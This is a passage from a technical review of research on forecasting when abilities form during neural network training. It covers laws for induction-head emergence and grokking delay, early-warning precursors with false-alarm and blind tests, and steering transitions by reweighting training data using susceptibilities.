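Six of the 35 networks belong to Pythia, a family of language models that the nonprofit EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training. All six used B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, so the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens.

A later study, Li's *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), seems to place the change later in training. It measured attention heads in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. In both, the main previous-token head's score rose from 0.37 at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) to 0.95 at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), and induction followed in the same interval.

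Much of the disagreement arises because Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise, while the jump Li observed is its steepest part. Li found every head at the level of random weights up to 0.5 billion tokens, so the first rise came between 0.5 and 1.07 billion, and the formula's date falls in that range. But the first head to rise was the previous-token head, a precursor of induction. If the induction heads themselves began to rise only after step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), the formula is early by at least 250 million tokens. The public checkpoints are too far apart to show whether they did.

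The formula's date is also not an independent forecast, because the formula was fitted partly to the Pythia models. Aoyama and colleagues also refitted it to only the six settings in the table above, which allows a better check because none of them is a Pythia model. The refitted formula predicts emergence in Pythia at about 0.69 billion tokens. This also falls inside the gap, even though Pythia processes four times as many tokens per step as any of the six.

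A stricter definition moves the date much further. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) required at least three heads that were 50 times as selective for induction as a baseline, and it used widely spaced checkpoints. By that standard, induction in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model arrives at about 6 billion tokens, seven times the number the formula gives. Testing such a law therefore requires its own definition of the event and checkpoints dense enough to apply it, which for Pythia can mean retraining the model. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the public checkpoints too coarse to follow the formation of induction heads, so it retrained a 14-million-weight version and saved it every 100 steps.

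### Whether induction heads form at all

A formula that predicts when induction heads will appear assumes that they will appear. Aoyama and colleagues studied that assumption separately, using two measures of repetition. Frequency, f, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same passage. Reliability, q, is the probability that such a token is followed by the same token as before.

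They generated artificial text with 60 combinations of f and q, using the statistics of token pairs in web text, and trained one network on each. Heads formed in some networks and not in others, with a fairly clear boundary between them:

q = 0.156 · f^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens are repeats, the reliability has to exceed about 0.37, but if half are, 0.20 is enough. Reliability matters more than frequency, and a reliability of 0.1 was too low at every frequency tested. Close to the boundary, other properties of the data also mattered. In one case, heads formed only when the data had both a few very common words, as in real language, and categories of words with similar uses.

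This boundary has weaker support than the formula for the date. The researchers fitted it to all 60 networks without holding any out to test it. Their measurements also suggest that it doesn't apply to real text. In 64-token passages from their web data, f averaged 0.17 and q averaged 0.07, below the q of about 0.30 that the boundary requires. In 1,024-token passages, q was 0.14, below the required 0.21. Yet induction heads formed in networks trained on that text at both context sizes.

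One possible reason is that the artificial text spreads repetition evenly over all tokens. In real text, a name or technical term may repeat far more reliably than the average word, and a network could learn to copy from those cases. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how realistic their even spread is. For now, the boundary shows which properties of the data matter, but developers can't use it to predict whether a particular dataset will produce induction heads.

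### A law for the grokking delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, fitted a law to the time between memorization and generalization. The law is based on weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηδ at each step, where η is the learning rate and δ is the strength of weight decay. This multiplies V, the sum of the squares of all the weights, by about 1 − 2ηδ, so V would shrink exponentially under weight decay alone.

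In practice V shrinks more slowly, because the updates that AdamW computes from the loss counteract part of the decay. Truong and colleagues describe this with a correction factor k:

V(t) ≈ V_mem · exp(−2kηδt)

Here t counts steps since memorization, which they define as 99% accuracy on the training data, and V_mem is the value of V at that point. They assume that the network generalizes when V reaches a threshold V\*. Solving for the time gives the law:

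delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V\*) / (2kηδ)

They estimated k and V\* from ten runs on arithmetic modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. The median k was 0.252, so V shrank at about a quarter of the rate that weight decay alone would produce. They set V\* to 2,501, the median value of V when test accuracy reached 50%.

At this setting, V takes about 2,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7). In a typical network, V is about 11,800 at memorization, 4.7 times the threshold. The natural logarithm of 4.7 is about 1.55, so the law gives a delay of about 1.55 × 2,000, or 3,100 steps. Networks at this setting memorize at about step 200 and generalize at about step 3,000, a delay of about 2,800 steps.

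### How well the law predicted new runs

Truong and colleagues then kept both constants fixed and predicted the timing of 26 runs of a one-layer transformer with other learning rates and weight decays. The slowest run took 41 times as long as the fastest, and the average error was 17.7%. Runs that shared the calibration setting differed by about 20%, so that error is close to the lowest possible with a single prediction per setting.

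The law did worse when the size of the task changed. These are some of the settings they tested:

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Modulus | Median step at generalization | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 97 | 1,400 | 15.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 97 | 7,700 | 30.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.194 | 97 | 23,900 | 17.4% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 97 | 35,600 | 10.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.097 | 97 | 45,550 | 17.8% |
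| 0.001 | 1 | 89 | 2,900 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 67 | 4,800 | 45.9% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 53 | 8,100 | 69.5% |

Part of the law's error at modulus 53 comes from the threshold, which was about 1,200 there instead of 2,501. But even with the correct threshold, the law would predict only about 3,600 steps, less than half the observed time. Something other than the size of the weights must have slowed these networks down.

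Including the runs that used other moduli or a network without attention raised the average error to 23.3% over 46 runs. The result for the network without attention is not fully independent, because four of the ten calibration runs also used that type.

Most of the law's accuracy comes from the settings, not the measured weights. A cruder rule, which a developer could apply before training, starts from the 3,000 steps of the calibration setting and assumes that the time is inversely proportional to ηδ. This rule misses the median times by about 23% on average across the nine modulus-97 settings that make up the 26 runs. It also agrees with the theorem of Xu and colleagues that, when weight decay is weak, the delay in generalization is inversely proportional to its strength. In the transformer experiments, the delay varied with weight decay to the power −1.26 ± 0.21, so inverse proportionality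 is a reasonable approximation but may understate the effect.

The full law requires V_mem, so it can't be used to forecast until the network has memorized its training data. This loses little lead time, since at the calibration setting more than 90% of the wait remains at that point.

### Freezing the weights

Truong and colleagues also tested whether the shrinking of the weights causes generalization. They trained three networks normally, and all three generalized. In three others, they rescaled the weights after every step to keep V at its value at memorization, and in three more they switched off weight decay at that point. None of these six generalized within 30,000 steps.

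Another intervention did not fit the law. Multiplying all the weights by 0.9 at memorization reduced V by 19%. By the formula, generalization should have come about 420 steps sooner, but it came a median of 80 steps later, with a confidence interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. With only three networks, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the size of the weights alone does not determine when generalization comes.

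The researchers' explanation is that the weights also have to change direction. At modulus 97, networks generalized once their weights had turned about 47 degrees from their direction at memorization. The frozen networks turned only about 12 degrees, and rescaling doesn't turn the weights at all. This may also help explain the failure at modulus 53, where the weights had to turn 73 degrees.

A follow-up changes what the freezing experiments mean. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, worked mainly with a simpler network that has no attention and no normalization layers. They first measured the weight norm, the square root of V, at which it normally generalizes. Then they held the norm at a fixed multiple of that value throughout the rest of training. The networks generalized at every norm they tried in this experiment, but higher norms took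 much longer:

| Norm held, relative to its normal value at generalization | Median steps to generalize |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Over most of this range, the time grew exponentially with the norm. At the highest norm, no network generalized before step 20,000, so stopping there would have made it look as if a high norm prevents grokking. In the earlier freezing experiment, the norm was about 2.2 times its threshold value, well above anything in this table, and 30,000 steps were probably too few to show whether grokking was prevented or only delayed. The comparison is only approximate because the earlier networks had normalization layers, which weaken the link between the size of the weights and the network's output.

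V\* is therefore roughly the value that V has reached by the time a network generalizes under ordinary weight decay, not a threshold that the network must cross. The law can still predict the timing of generalization well in that situation, but there is no reason to expect it to hold when something else controls the weights.

Without weight decay, the formula gives an infinite delay, but the network in Power and colleagues' most striking run eventually generalized without it. The follow-up also cites reports of grokking in which the weight norm grows. The first study did not test for false alarms, since its error rates cover only runs that generalized. Networks with a weight decay of 0.01 had not generalized after 50,000 steps. The law predicts that they would do so at around 300,000 steps, but nobody trained them long enough to check.

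### What a fitted law can forecast

Both laws gave useful forecasts for runs that were not used to fit them, one before training began and the other soon after. But they forecast only the timing of a known event, and neither would give any sign of an ability that nobody had thought to measure.

Fitting these laws also requires training the earlier runs, which took little compute here. All 103 grokking runs together took about four and a half hours on one graphics card, and most of the networks used to fit the induction law were tiny by current standards. But the constants may need refitting for each new kind of network. Truong and colleagues found values of k from 0.175 to 0.37 across four architectures, and both extremes came from two-layer transformers.

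The induction law predicts the same date for every seed, so it would miss the spread in timing among Howe's 30 transformers. The grokking law could distinguish between seeds because it uses each network's own weights. But its error is about as large as the spread between seeds, and Truong and colleagues don't show that it can tell early runs from late ones. Forecasting that difference requires a measurement more closely tied to the structure that is forming, such as the strength of the previous-token head.

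A forecast of when the whole group will form is still enough for some decisions. A researcher who expects induction heads at about step 2,800, give or take 40%, can save checkpoints densely between steps 1,500 and 4,000 and sparsely elsewhere. A developer can also estimate how a different batch size or weight decay would shift the transition, although an earlier transition isn't always better. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments with a context size of 1,024, induction heads formed in fewer steps as batch size increased, but the final loss on held-out text was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger sizes.

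## Early signs within a run: forecasts made before the transition arrives

The fitted laws predict the same, or nearly the same, transition time for every run with the same settings. To forecast the transition in a particular run, researchers need a measurement from that run that changes beforehand. They have found many candidates since 2022, but an early rise in a finished run is not yet a forecast, because researchers usually chose the measurement, or set its threshold, after they knew what had happened.

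### Hidden progress

Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the idea in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), using a task on which the loss typically stays flat for most of training and then drops. The input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to find out which k matter, for example which 3 out of 50. If it has even one position wrong, its answers are right only half the time, so knowing only some of the positions doesn't lower the loss.

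Barak and colleagues concluded that a network on such a plateau is not searching at random, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost at once and none of their million runs did. In networks simple enough to analyze, they showed that the slope of the loss differs between relevant and irrelevant inputs from the first step, and that SGD gradually amplifies the difference. They therefore tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This change grew during the plateau, and it behaved differently when the network trained on random answers.

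They define a progress measure as a quantity that depends on the current weights and predicts how long success will take. Theirs can be computed during a run, without the finished network, but they used it to explain the plateau and did not set a threshold or forecast when a run would succeed. It may matter more for forecasting that networks with the same starting weights succeeded at similar times even when they trained on different random examples. On this task, then, much of the variation between seeds is already fixed at step 0.

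The progress measures for grokking require more prior knowledge. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the loss computed without the key frequencies began to rise around step 1,400, about 8,000 steps before the test loss dropped. Only someone who already knew the frequencies could have used that rise as a warning, and the researchers got them from the finished network. They also tracked how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies, whichever those were, which requires knowing only that the network will add by rotation. But this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling, which was too late to forecast the drop. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had no way to predict the timing in advance.

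*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the same two measures to other operations from group theory, the branch of algebra that generalizes addition, and found the same three overlapping phases. The method works on more than one task, but it still starts from a trained network whose algorithm researchers have worked out.

### Structure that forms before an ability

Researchers have also found precursors in networks trained on ordinary text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads learn to link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object. The researchers scored this pattern by how often the best head for each grammatical relation picked out the right partner word, and grammatical ability by how often the model preferred the correct sentence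 in a pair.

Both scores rose abruptly between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the attention pattern's score rose first. When the researchers penalized the pattern throughout training, accuracy on the sentence pairs at step 100,000 was 67% instead of 74%. This is good evidence that the ability depends on the pattern, but the researchers didn't forecast either rise. They dated each one by finding the sharpest bend in the curve, which requires measurements from after the bend. The strength of the pattern also didn't correlate with the model's abilities across seeds, so it is a poor guide to how well a particular network will do.

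Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for precursors without first analyzing how a finished network works. They trained transformers on ten tasks with well-known algorithms, such as binary addition and graph search, and listed the intermediate values that a textbook algorithm would compute, including the carry bits for addition. They then trained linear probes, which are simple models, to predict these values from a network's internal activity.

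In several tasks, the probes found intermediate values, which Naidu and colleagues call "quiet features", while the loss was still flat or falling slowly. Many of these features were essential. In networks that added 16-bit numbers, erasing the carry bits reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points more than erasing a random direction did, and for 64-bit numbers the difference was 75 points. The loss probably changed little at first because such tasks need every step to work, so correct carries alone bring little benefit.

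Naidu and colleagues suggest that probes like these could be run during training to warn of an approaching ability. They didn't test this by setting an alarm level in advance or counting cases in which the carries formed but addition never followed. The method also depends on guessing the right algorithm. Erasing another quiet feature, a digit of the first number, made no difference to 16-bit addition. The probes also did worse again on many features after the transition, perhaps because the networks had switched to a different representation.

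### Signs that grokking is coming

One thing to forecast in grokking is whether the network will generalize at all. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps and compared this with accuracy on held-out sums at step 10,000. Mapped across these combinations, oscillation strength and accuracy showed similar patterns. In one example, the network memorized its training data within 300 steps and generalized around step 7,000, so a reliable sign at step 400 would come thousands of steps before generalization.

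This comes closer to a forecast than most early work, because the measurement ends long before the outcome. But it doesn't predict when the outcome will occur, and the main evidence is a visual resemblance between two maps, with no error rate. Each point on the maps also has a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. These settings affect both the oscillations and the outcome, so measuring the oscillations may add little to what could be predicted from the settings alone.

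*Less is More* (2025) tracked the local dimension of a network's internal representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary around a typical token. On addition modulo 197, this number rose at first in every network. It then fell in the networks that generalized and stayed mostly flat in those trained on only 10% or 15% of the sums, which did not generalize within 60,000 steps. The paper describes this as predicting grokking, but the fall began as validation accuracy started to rise, so it detects a change already under way. The measure could still be useful without validation data, because it needs only the training data.

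The signal studied by Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, does come early. Xu takes one training step on batch A and one on batch B, then goes back and takes them in the opposite order. The commutator defect measures how far apart the two results are:

defect = ‖*w*(AB) − *w*(BA)‖ / ( ‖η*g*(A)‖ · ‖η*g*(B)‖ )

Here *w*(AB) stands for the weights after a step on A and then on B, and η*g*(A) and η*g*(B) are the separate steps from the starting point. If the loss surface has no curvature, the order of the steps makes no difference and the defect is zero. An alarm requires the defect to reach both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum.

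Xu tested this on SCAN, a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on tracking the depth of nested parentheses. The alarm came before generalization in every run that produced one. But runs with the same learning rate show how little it indicates about the date:

| Task | Learning rate | Step of the alarm | Step at generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
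| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Parentheses | 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Parentheses | 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Parentheses | 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |

Xu also fitted a power law between the lead time and the time of grokking, and on SCAN it explains 99% of the variation. The law can't be used to forecast, since it takes the time of grokking as its input. The close fit is also nearly automatic, because when the alarm comes very early, the lead time is almost the whole time to grokking. False alarms are also a concern, because in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold even in networks that didn't grok, well past the tenfold threshold in the alarm rule.

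Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, did count false alarms. At each step they recorded the log-probabilities that a small transformer gave to the correct answers for 100 training examples. Over short windows, they fitted a linear rule for how the distribution of these values was changing. When the rule fits badly, the network's behavior has stopped changing in a simple way. They raised an alarm when the misfit exceeded a multiple of its usual level in that run, and tried several rules on new seeds:

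| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the usual misfit, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The researchers chose the middle rule before the test. On another set of seeds, it raised almost no alarms and caught none of the grokking runs. Training stopped at 6,000 steps, so a few of the networks that set off false alarms might have generalized later. Even so, a monitor that raises an alarm in half of the runs where no transition occurs is of limited use. The researchers present it as a way to find periods that deserve closer inspection.

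The size of the weights is a simpler signal, but *ILDR* (2026) argues that it usually shifts at or after the transition, too late for a warning. It can shift earlier, as in Nanda and colleagues' main run, where the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation. Even then, a forecaster can't tell from a smooth decline when generalization will come without also knowing how far the weights have to shrink. The fitted law for the grokking delay relies on an estimate of this from earlier runs.

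### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

Howe set out to treat early signs of a transition as forecasts and score them. He states that no earlier work had reported lead times at a controlled false-alarm rate, but Wang, Ying and Kanamori had done so two months earlier. Their work did not include intervals for the transition's date or a blind test.

He trained his 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and passages repeat at varying distances. If the distance were fixed, a network could copy by looking back a set number of positions and would not need an induction head. The event to be forecast occurs when the network's gain from repetition in a random sequence reaches 2 nats in two evaluations in a row. At that level, the network typically gives the right token about seven times the probability it would without the repetition.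 The alarm goes off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reaches 0.10.

This circuit-based alarm ranked the runs almost perfectly a median of 975 steps before the transition, while the best loss threshold gave only 50 steps of warning. The alarm's lead was also regular, mostly between 825 and 1,125 steps. Howe also tested the slight improvement in copying that comes before the steep rise, but it had no relation to the transition date, with a correlation of −0.03.

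To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 more networks that could not learn induction. Ten had two layers but saw the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer. None triggered the alarm. Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form in the two-layer networks anyway, but their highest scores were between 0.036 and 0.061. In this language, a network needs only the current token to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token is useful only when passages repeat.

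He used split conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors, to turn the alarm into a forecast of when the event would occur. He measured the forecast errors in 15 of the runs, chose a width that should cover 90% of such errors, and checked it on the other 15. The resulting 300-step intervals contained the event in every held-out run.

### Blind tests

These results all came from one configuration, and the forecaster was built with that configuration in mind. Howe therefore recorded the full rule in a public code repository before he trained the test networks. The rule raises an alarm at 0.10 and predicts an event 825 to 1,125 steps later. He did not have an outside registry, but the dated record still prevents the most common problem in this literature, which is choosing a threshold after seeing the outcome.

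For the first blind test, he made the network wider and the repetition sparser. The interval contained the event in 10 of 10 runs. For the second, he generated a new language with different probabilities for which token follows which. The interval contained the event in 9 of 10 runs, as expected of a 90% interval. The median lead was again about 1,000 steps. Each test also included three networks that could not learn induction, and none of them triggered an alarm.

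### A language that misled the precursor

The previous-token head had raised no false alarms partly because it had only one use in the artificial language. Howe then designed a new language in which the probabilities for the next token depend on the previous token as well as the current one, so a network benefits from attending to the previous token even if nothing repeats.

He trained ten networks on this language under conditions that prevented induction. The previous-token head still formed in all ten, raising a false alarm in each between steps 650 and 4,400. The head was a sign of induction only where induction was the main reason it formed. This is a serious problem for monitoring a real language model, because in ordinary text the previous token is useful for many things besides copying.

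Howe fixed the rule by requiring two signals at the same evaluation: the previous-token score and an early, partial improvement in copying. Neither signal was reliable alone, because the improvement in copying also triggered brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Requiring both eliminated false alarms in the blocked networks of either language. In ten networks that could learn induction, the joint alarms came in exactly the same order as the transitions, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

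The repair changes the event being forecast, because the joint alarm waits until copying has begun to improve. It predicts when a weak ability will become strong, not when the ability first appears. That is enough for many purposes, but lead times measured to the 2-nat mark are longer than they would be if measured to the first measurable improvement.

Across all the tests, the suitable version of the alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, a developer monitoring hundreds of possible abilities would get many false alarms.

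### A ratio instead of a fixed delay

To find out why the fixed delay of about 975 steps had held through two changes of configuration, Howe halved and doubled the learning rate and the batch size. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The original interval would have missed such runs by about a thousand steps. It had passed the first two blind tests because the configuration changes in those tests left the overall speed of learning about the same.

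When Howe pooled 80 runs from all his experiments, he found that the ratio between the two times was much more stable than the difference. The alarm typically came 84% of the way from the start of training to the event, and in every run it came between 74% and 90% of the way. Turning this around gives the forecast:

time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

with a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the time of the alarm. If the precursor crosses its threshold at step 5,000, the rule puts the event at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800.

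Howe found this pattern after the fact, so he fixed the range and ran a third blind test at a learning rate he had not used before. All five events fell inside the range. That alone is a modest result, because the range is wide enough to contain all 80 earlier runs. The point forecast did better, since the actual ratios were between 1.160 and 1.226, within about 3% of the forecast.

The ratio applies more generally than the fixed delay but is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,000, it gives a range 1,250 steps wide, four times the width of the original interval. The events in the first 30 runs were spread over only 1,750 steps, so a range this wide adds little for someone who already has runs at the same settings, and the fixed delay is the better choice. The ratio is more useful when the settings are new and the speed of learning is unknown. The law based on batch and context size also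 applies to new settings and can be used before training starts, but its errors are larger.

Nobody has explained why the ratio is about 1.19. Howe hypothesizes that different structures compete for the same updates, so anything that slows the network down stretches the whole sequence in proportion. Without an explanation, there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for another ability or architecture.

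### Failures on grokking

Howe developed his scoring rules on 466 grokking runs, where the results were much less orderly. The networks learned either modular arithmetic or handwritten digits. In many runs he intervened, for example by holding the size of the weights constant, and these interventions changed the time of generalization by up to a factor of 100.

Under familiar conditions, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps of notice on new seeds, 60% of the delay before generalization. It failed when Howe trained it on ordinary runs and tested it on the altered ones. It had learned to use the size of the weights to avoid false alarms, and his interventions had broken the usual link between that size and generalization. A forecaster based on weight size alone gave no notice. The fitted grokking-delay law has the same weakness, because it assumes that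 weight decay is shrinking the weights in the ordinary way.

A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave early notice in the altered runs, but it was prone to false alarms. The forecasters that raised few false alarms in familiar conditions gave no early notice in new ones. Howe got around this by combining the probe with a range of weight sizes in which generalization is possible. He took that range from earlier experiments rather than fitting it to the runs he was forecasting. The combination still gave a median of 12,400 steps of notice. However, it depended on understanding the mechanism, and thresholds fitted to digits did not work for arithmetic, nor did thresholds fitted to arithmetic work for digits.

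Early signs were misleading in two other cases. On the arithmetic tasks, some networks had built all the measured structure but were still prevented from generalizing. They showed more apparent progress than the successful networks did before their transitions, and no forecaster could keep its false alarms to 5%. Another probe, which needed no labeled data, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, which would have been the longest lead time in the study. In a follow-up test with predictions fixed in advance, it raised false alarms on new runs, and Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting his own interventions.

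### Public checkpoints

Howe also looked for the precursor in models that other groups had trained on real text. He examined five sets of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million weights, and two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the research institute AI2. Under the rule, the precursor counted as present once the previous-token score reached 0.10, and the ability once the copying gain reached 2 nats.

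| Models | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copying gain | Ability first seen at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.022 nats | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo, first generation | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

In all three families, a public checkpoint had the precursor without the ability, and none had the ability without the precursor. This supports the order of events in models that Howe did not design, but it doesn't test his forecasts of timing. With only one run per configuration, nobody can check whether seeds that develop the precursor earlier also develop the ability earlier. All five Pythia runs made the jump between the same two checkpoints, so the checkpoints don't show which run did so first.

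The checkpoints are also too far apart to test the ratio. In the Pythia models that Li examined, the heads were still at the level of random weights at 0.5 billion tokens. The precursor therefore crossed its threshold between 0.5 and 1.07 billion tokens, and the ability arrived between 1.07 and 2.1 billion, so any ratio from 1 to about 4 would fit. Testing the ratio would require several new runs of the same model with different seeds and closely spaced checkpoints. A university group could afford that for the smallest Pythia models.

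One Pythia model also lost much of its induction ability later in training, with its induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A correct forecast that an ability will arrive therefore doesn't imply that the finished model will have it.

### What such a forecast requires

Howe's results are the best evidence so far that researchers can forecast a transition in an individual run with a realistic margin of error. The results cover one ability, in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. He doesn't claim the method is ready for frontier models.

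The greatest obstacle is that these forecasts need a known precursor. Researchers knew to watch the previous-token head because they had analyzed trained networks and found that induction depends on it. Probing for the steps of a known algorithm, as Naidu and colleagues do, could extend this to some other tasks, but most of the abilities that worry safety researchers have no known algorithm. LLC stage detection doesn't need a precursor, but it doesn't identify what is forming.

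The alarm may also give little notice. The basic precursor alarm comes about five-sixths of the way to the event. In large models, induction heads form 1–2% of the way through training. If the alarm had the same relative timing there, which nobody has tested, it would come roughly 1,600 to 3,100 steps ahead in a run of a million steps. That would be enough time to save extra checkpoints or pause the run for a closer look. An ability that formed halfway through training would come with about 80,000 steps of notice, if it had a precursor with similar timing.

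A developer would also need runs in which the ability never appears, to measure how often the alarm is wrong. Companies usually train a frontier model only once and have no matching model in which a given ability was blocked. Howe recommends building a collection of blocked runs, including some in which the precursor is useful for another reason, and he thinks this is possible in principle at any scale. Removing repetition from the data was enough to block copying, but for a broader ability, such as planning, researchers would first have to find out which part of the data the model learns it from.

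## Intervention: changing the data to move a transition

Nobody knows which part of the training data most abilities depend on, though induction is an exception. Singular learning theory offers a way to estimate this from a trained network. Researchers can use the estimate to make another kind of forecast, about which way a stage will move if the training data changes, and can test it by changing the data and training again.

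### Susceptibilities

A network's susceptibility measures how much some property of the network would change if one kind of training example counted slightly more. It is analogous to magnetic susceptibility in physics, which measures how much a material's magnetization changes when the surrounding magnetic field changes slightly.

The property has to be an average over weights near a checkpoint, drawn with the same sampler that researchers use to estimate the LLC. For an attention head C, let φ(*w*) be the rise in loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. The average of φ is proportional to the head's own LLC. Its susceptibility to a token y that follows a context x is

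χ = −Cov[ φ(*w*), ℓ(*w*) − *L*(*w*) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on that one token, *L* is the average loss on all the data, and Cov is the covariance across the sampled weights. Suppose φ tends to be high for sampled weights that predict this token badly compared with the rest of the data. Counting the token more would make those weights less probable and lower the average of φ, so χ is negative. If φ is uncorrelated with ℓ − *L*, χ is zero, and counting the token slightly more has no effect on the head.

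The formula therefore estimates the effect of a data change from random variation around one checkpoint, before anyone makes the change. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as sentence openings and exponents in formulas. The paper explains the clusters by modes of the data, like those in the theory of linear networks. On this account, tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. Nobody can calculate the modes of text directly, because that would require the exact probability of every token in every context.

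### Inverting the response

Collecting the susceptibilities of several properties to several data patterns gives a matrix χ. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in the data and dμ the resulting changes in the properties. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run this relation backward. They choose the change they want in the network and solve for the data:

dh = χ† dμ

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest data change that produces the desired result when many would.

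An invented example shows how this works. A network has a copying head and a spelling head, and its data contain repeated phrases and word endings. The susceptibilities are:

| | Repeated phrases | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head | 4 | 1 |
| Spelling head | 2 | 3 |

Increasing repeated phrases by 0.1 would change the copying head's property by 0.4 and the spelling head's by 0.2. To change the copying head's property by 1 without changing the spelling head's, the changes in repeated phrases (a) and word endings (b) must satisfy 4a + b = 1 and 2a + 3b = 0. The solution is a = 0.3 and b = −0.2, so the developer would add repeated phrases and remove some word endings to cancel the effect on the spelling head.

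If the two heads responded almost identically, with 4 and 1.1 in the second row, the solution would be a = 2.75 and b = −10. Changes that large are far outside the range where the linear relation is reliable.

### Moving the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tested patterning on the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Earlier work had split these into principal components, the independent directions in which they vary most. The second component links tokens that complete a repeated pair to the heads of the induction circuit. It accounts for 2.2% of the variation, compared with 96% for the first.

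When the target is a single component, the inversion reduces to re-weighting tokens by their score on that component. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the tokens most associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four networks at each setting. They predicted that a lower weight would delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit and a higher weight would speed it up.

Both predictions were right. At a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and ended up stronger. The networks with unchanged weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at a weight of 4 often had three.

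Researchers already knew that induction heads learn from repetition, so they could have made the same predictions without susceptibilities. The experiment is better evidence that the method finds the relevant tokens. The earlier timing is still notable because more repeated pairs had no clear effect on timing in Aoyama and colleagues' networks.

At a weight of 0, the intervention also somewhat changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In a comparison of one network per setting, all three altered networks had a higher loss on the original data than the unaltered one, and the network without induction had the highest. The targeted component involves more than induction, since it contrasts repeated pairs with word endings in the data and the induction circuit with the other heads in the network.

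Wang and Murfet also tried to create a structure that the original network lacked. When tokens are mapped by their susceptibilities, spaces that follow long runs of other spaces form a "fin" that sticks out from the other points. Wang and Murfet expected long runs of another symbol to do the same, so they replaced about half of the closing curly brackets in the data with runs of up to 50. A new fin appeared, with its brackets ordered by how many others came before them, and the loss on the original data hardly changed. Wang and Murfet had correctly forecast what would form, but by analogy with an existing structure, not from the response equation.

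### Choosing between two algorithms

The second main experiment examined which of two algorithms a network would learn. The task is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Its answers on the excluded sequences show which algorithm it learned.

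Both algorithms fit the training data perfectly, so by the free energy formula the posterior favors the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one algorithm more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences in existing networks and compared the three networks closest to the nesting rule with the three closest to the counting rule.

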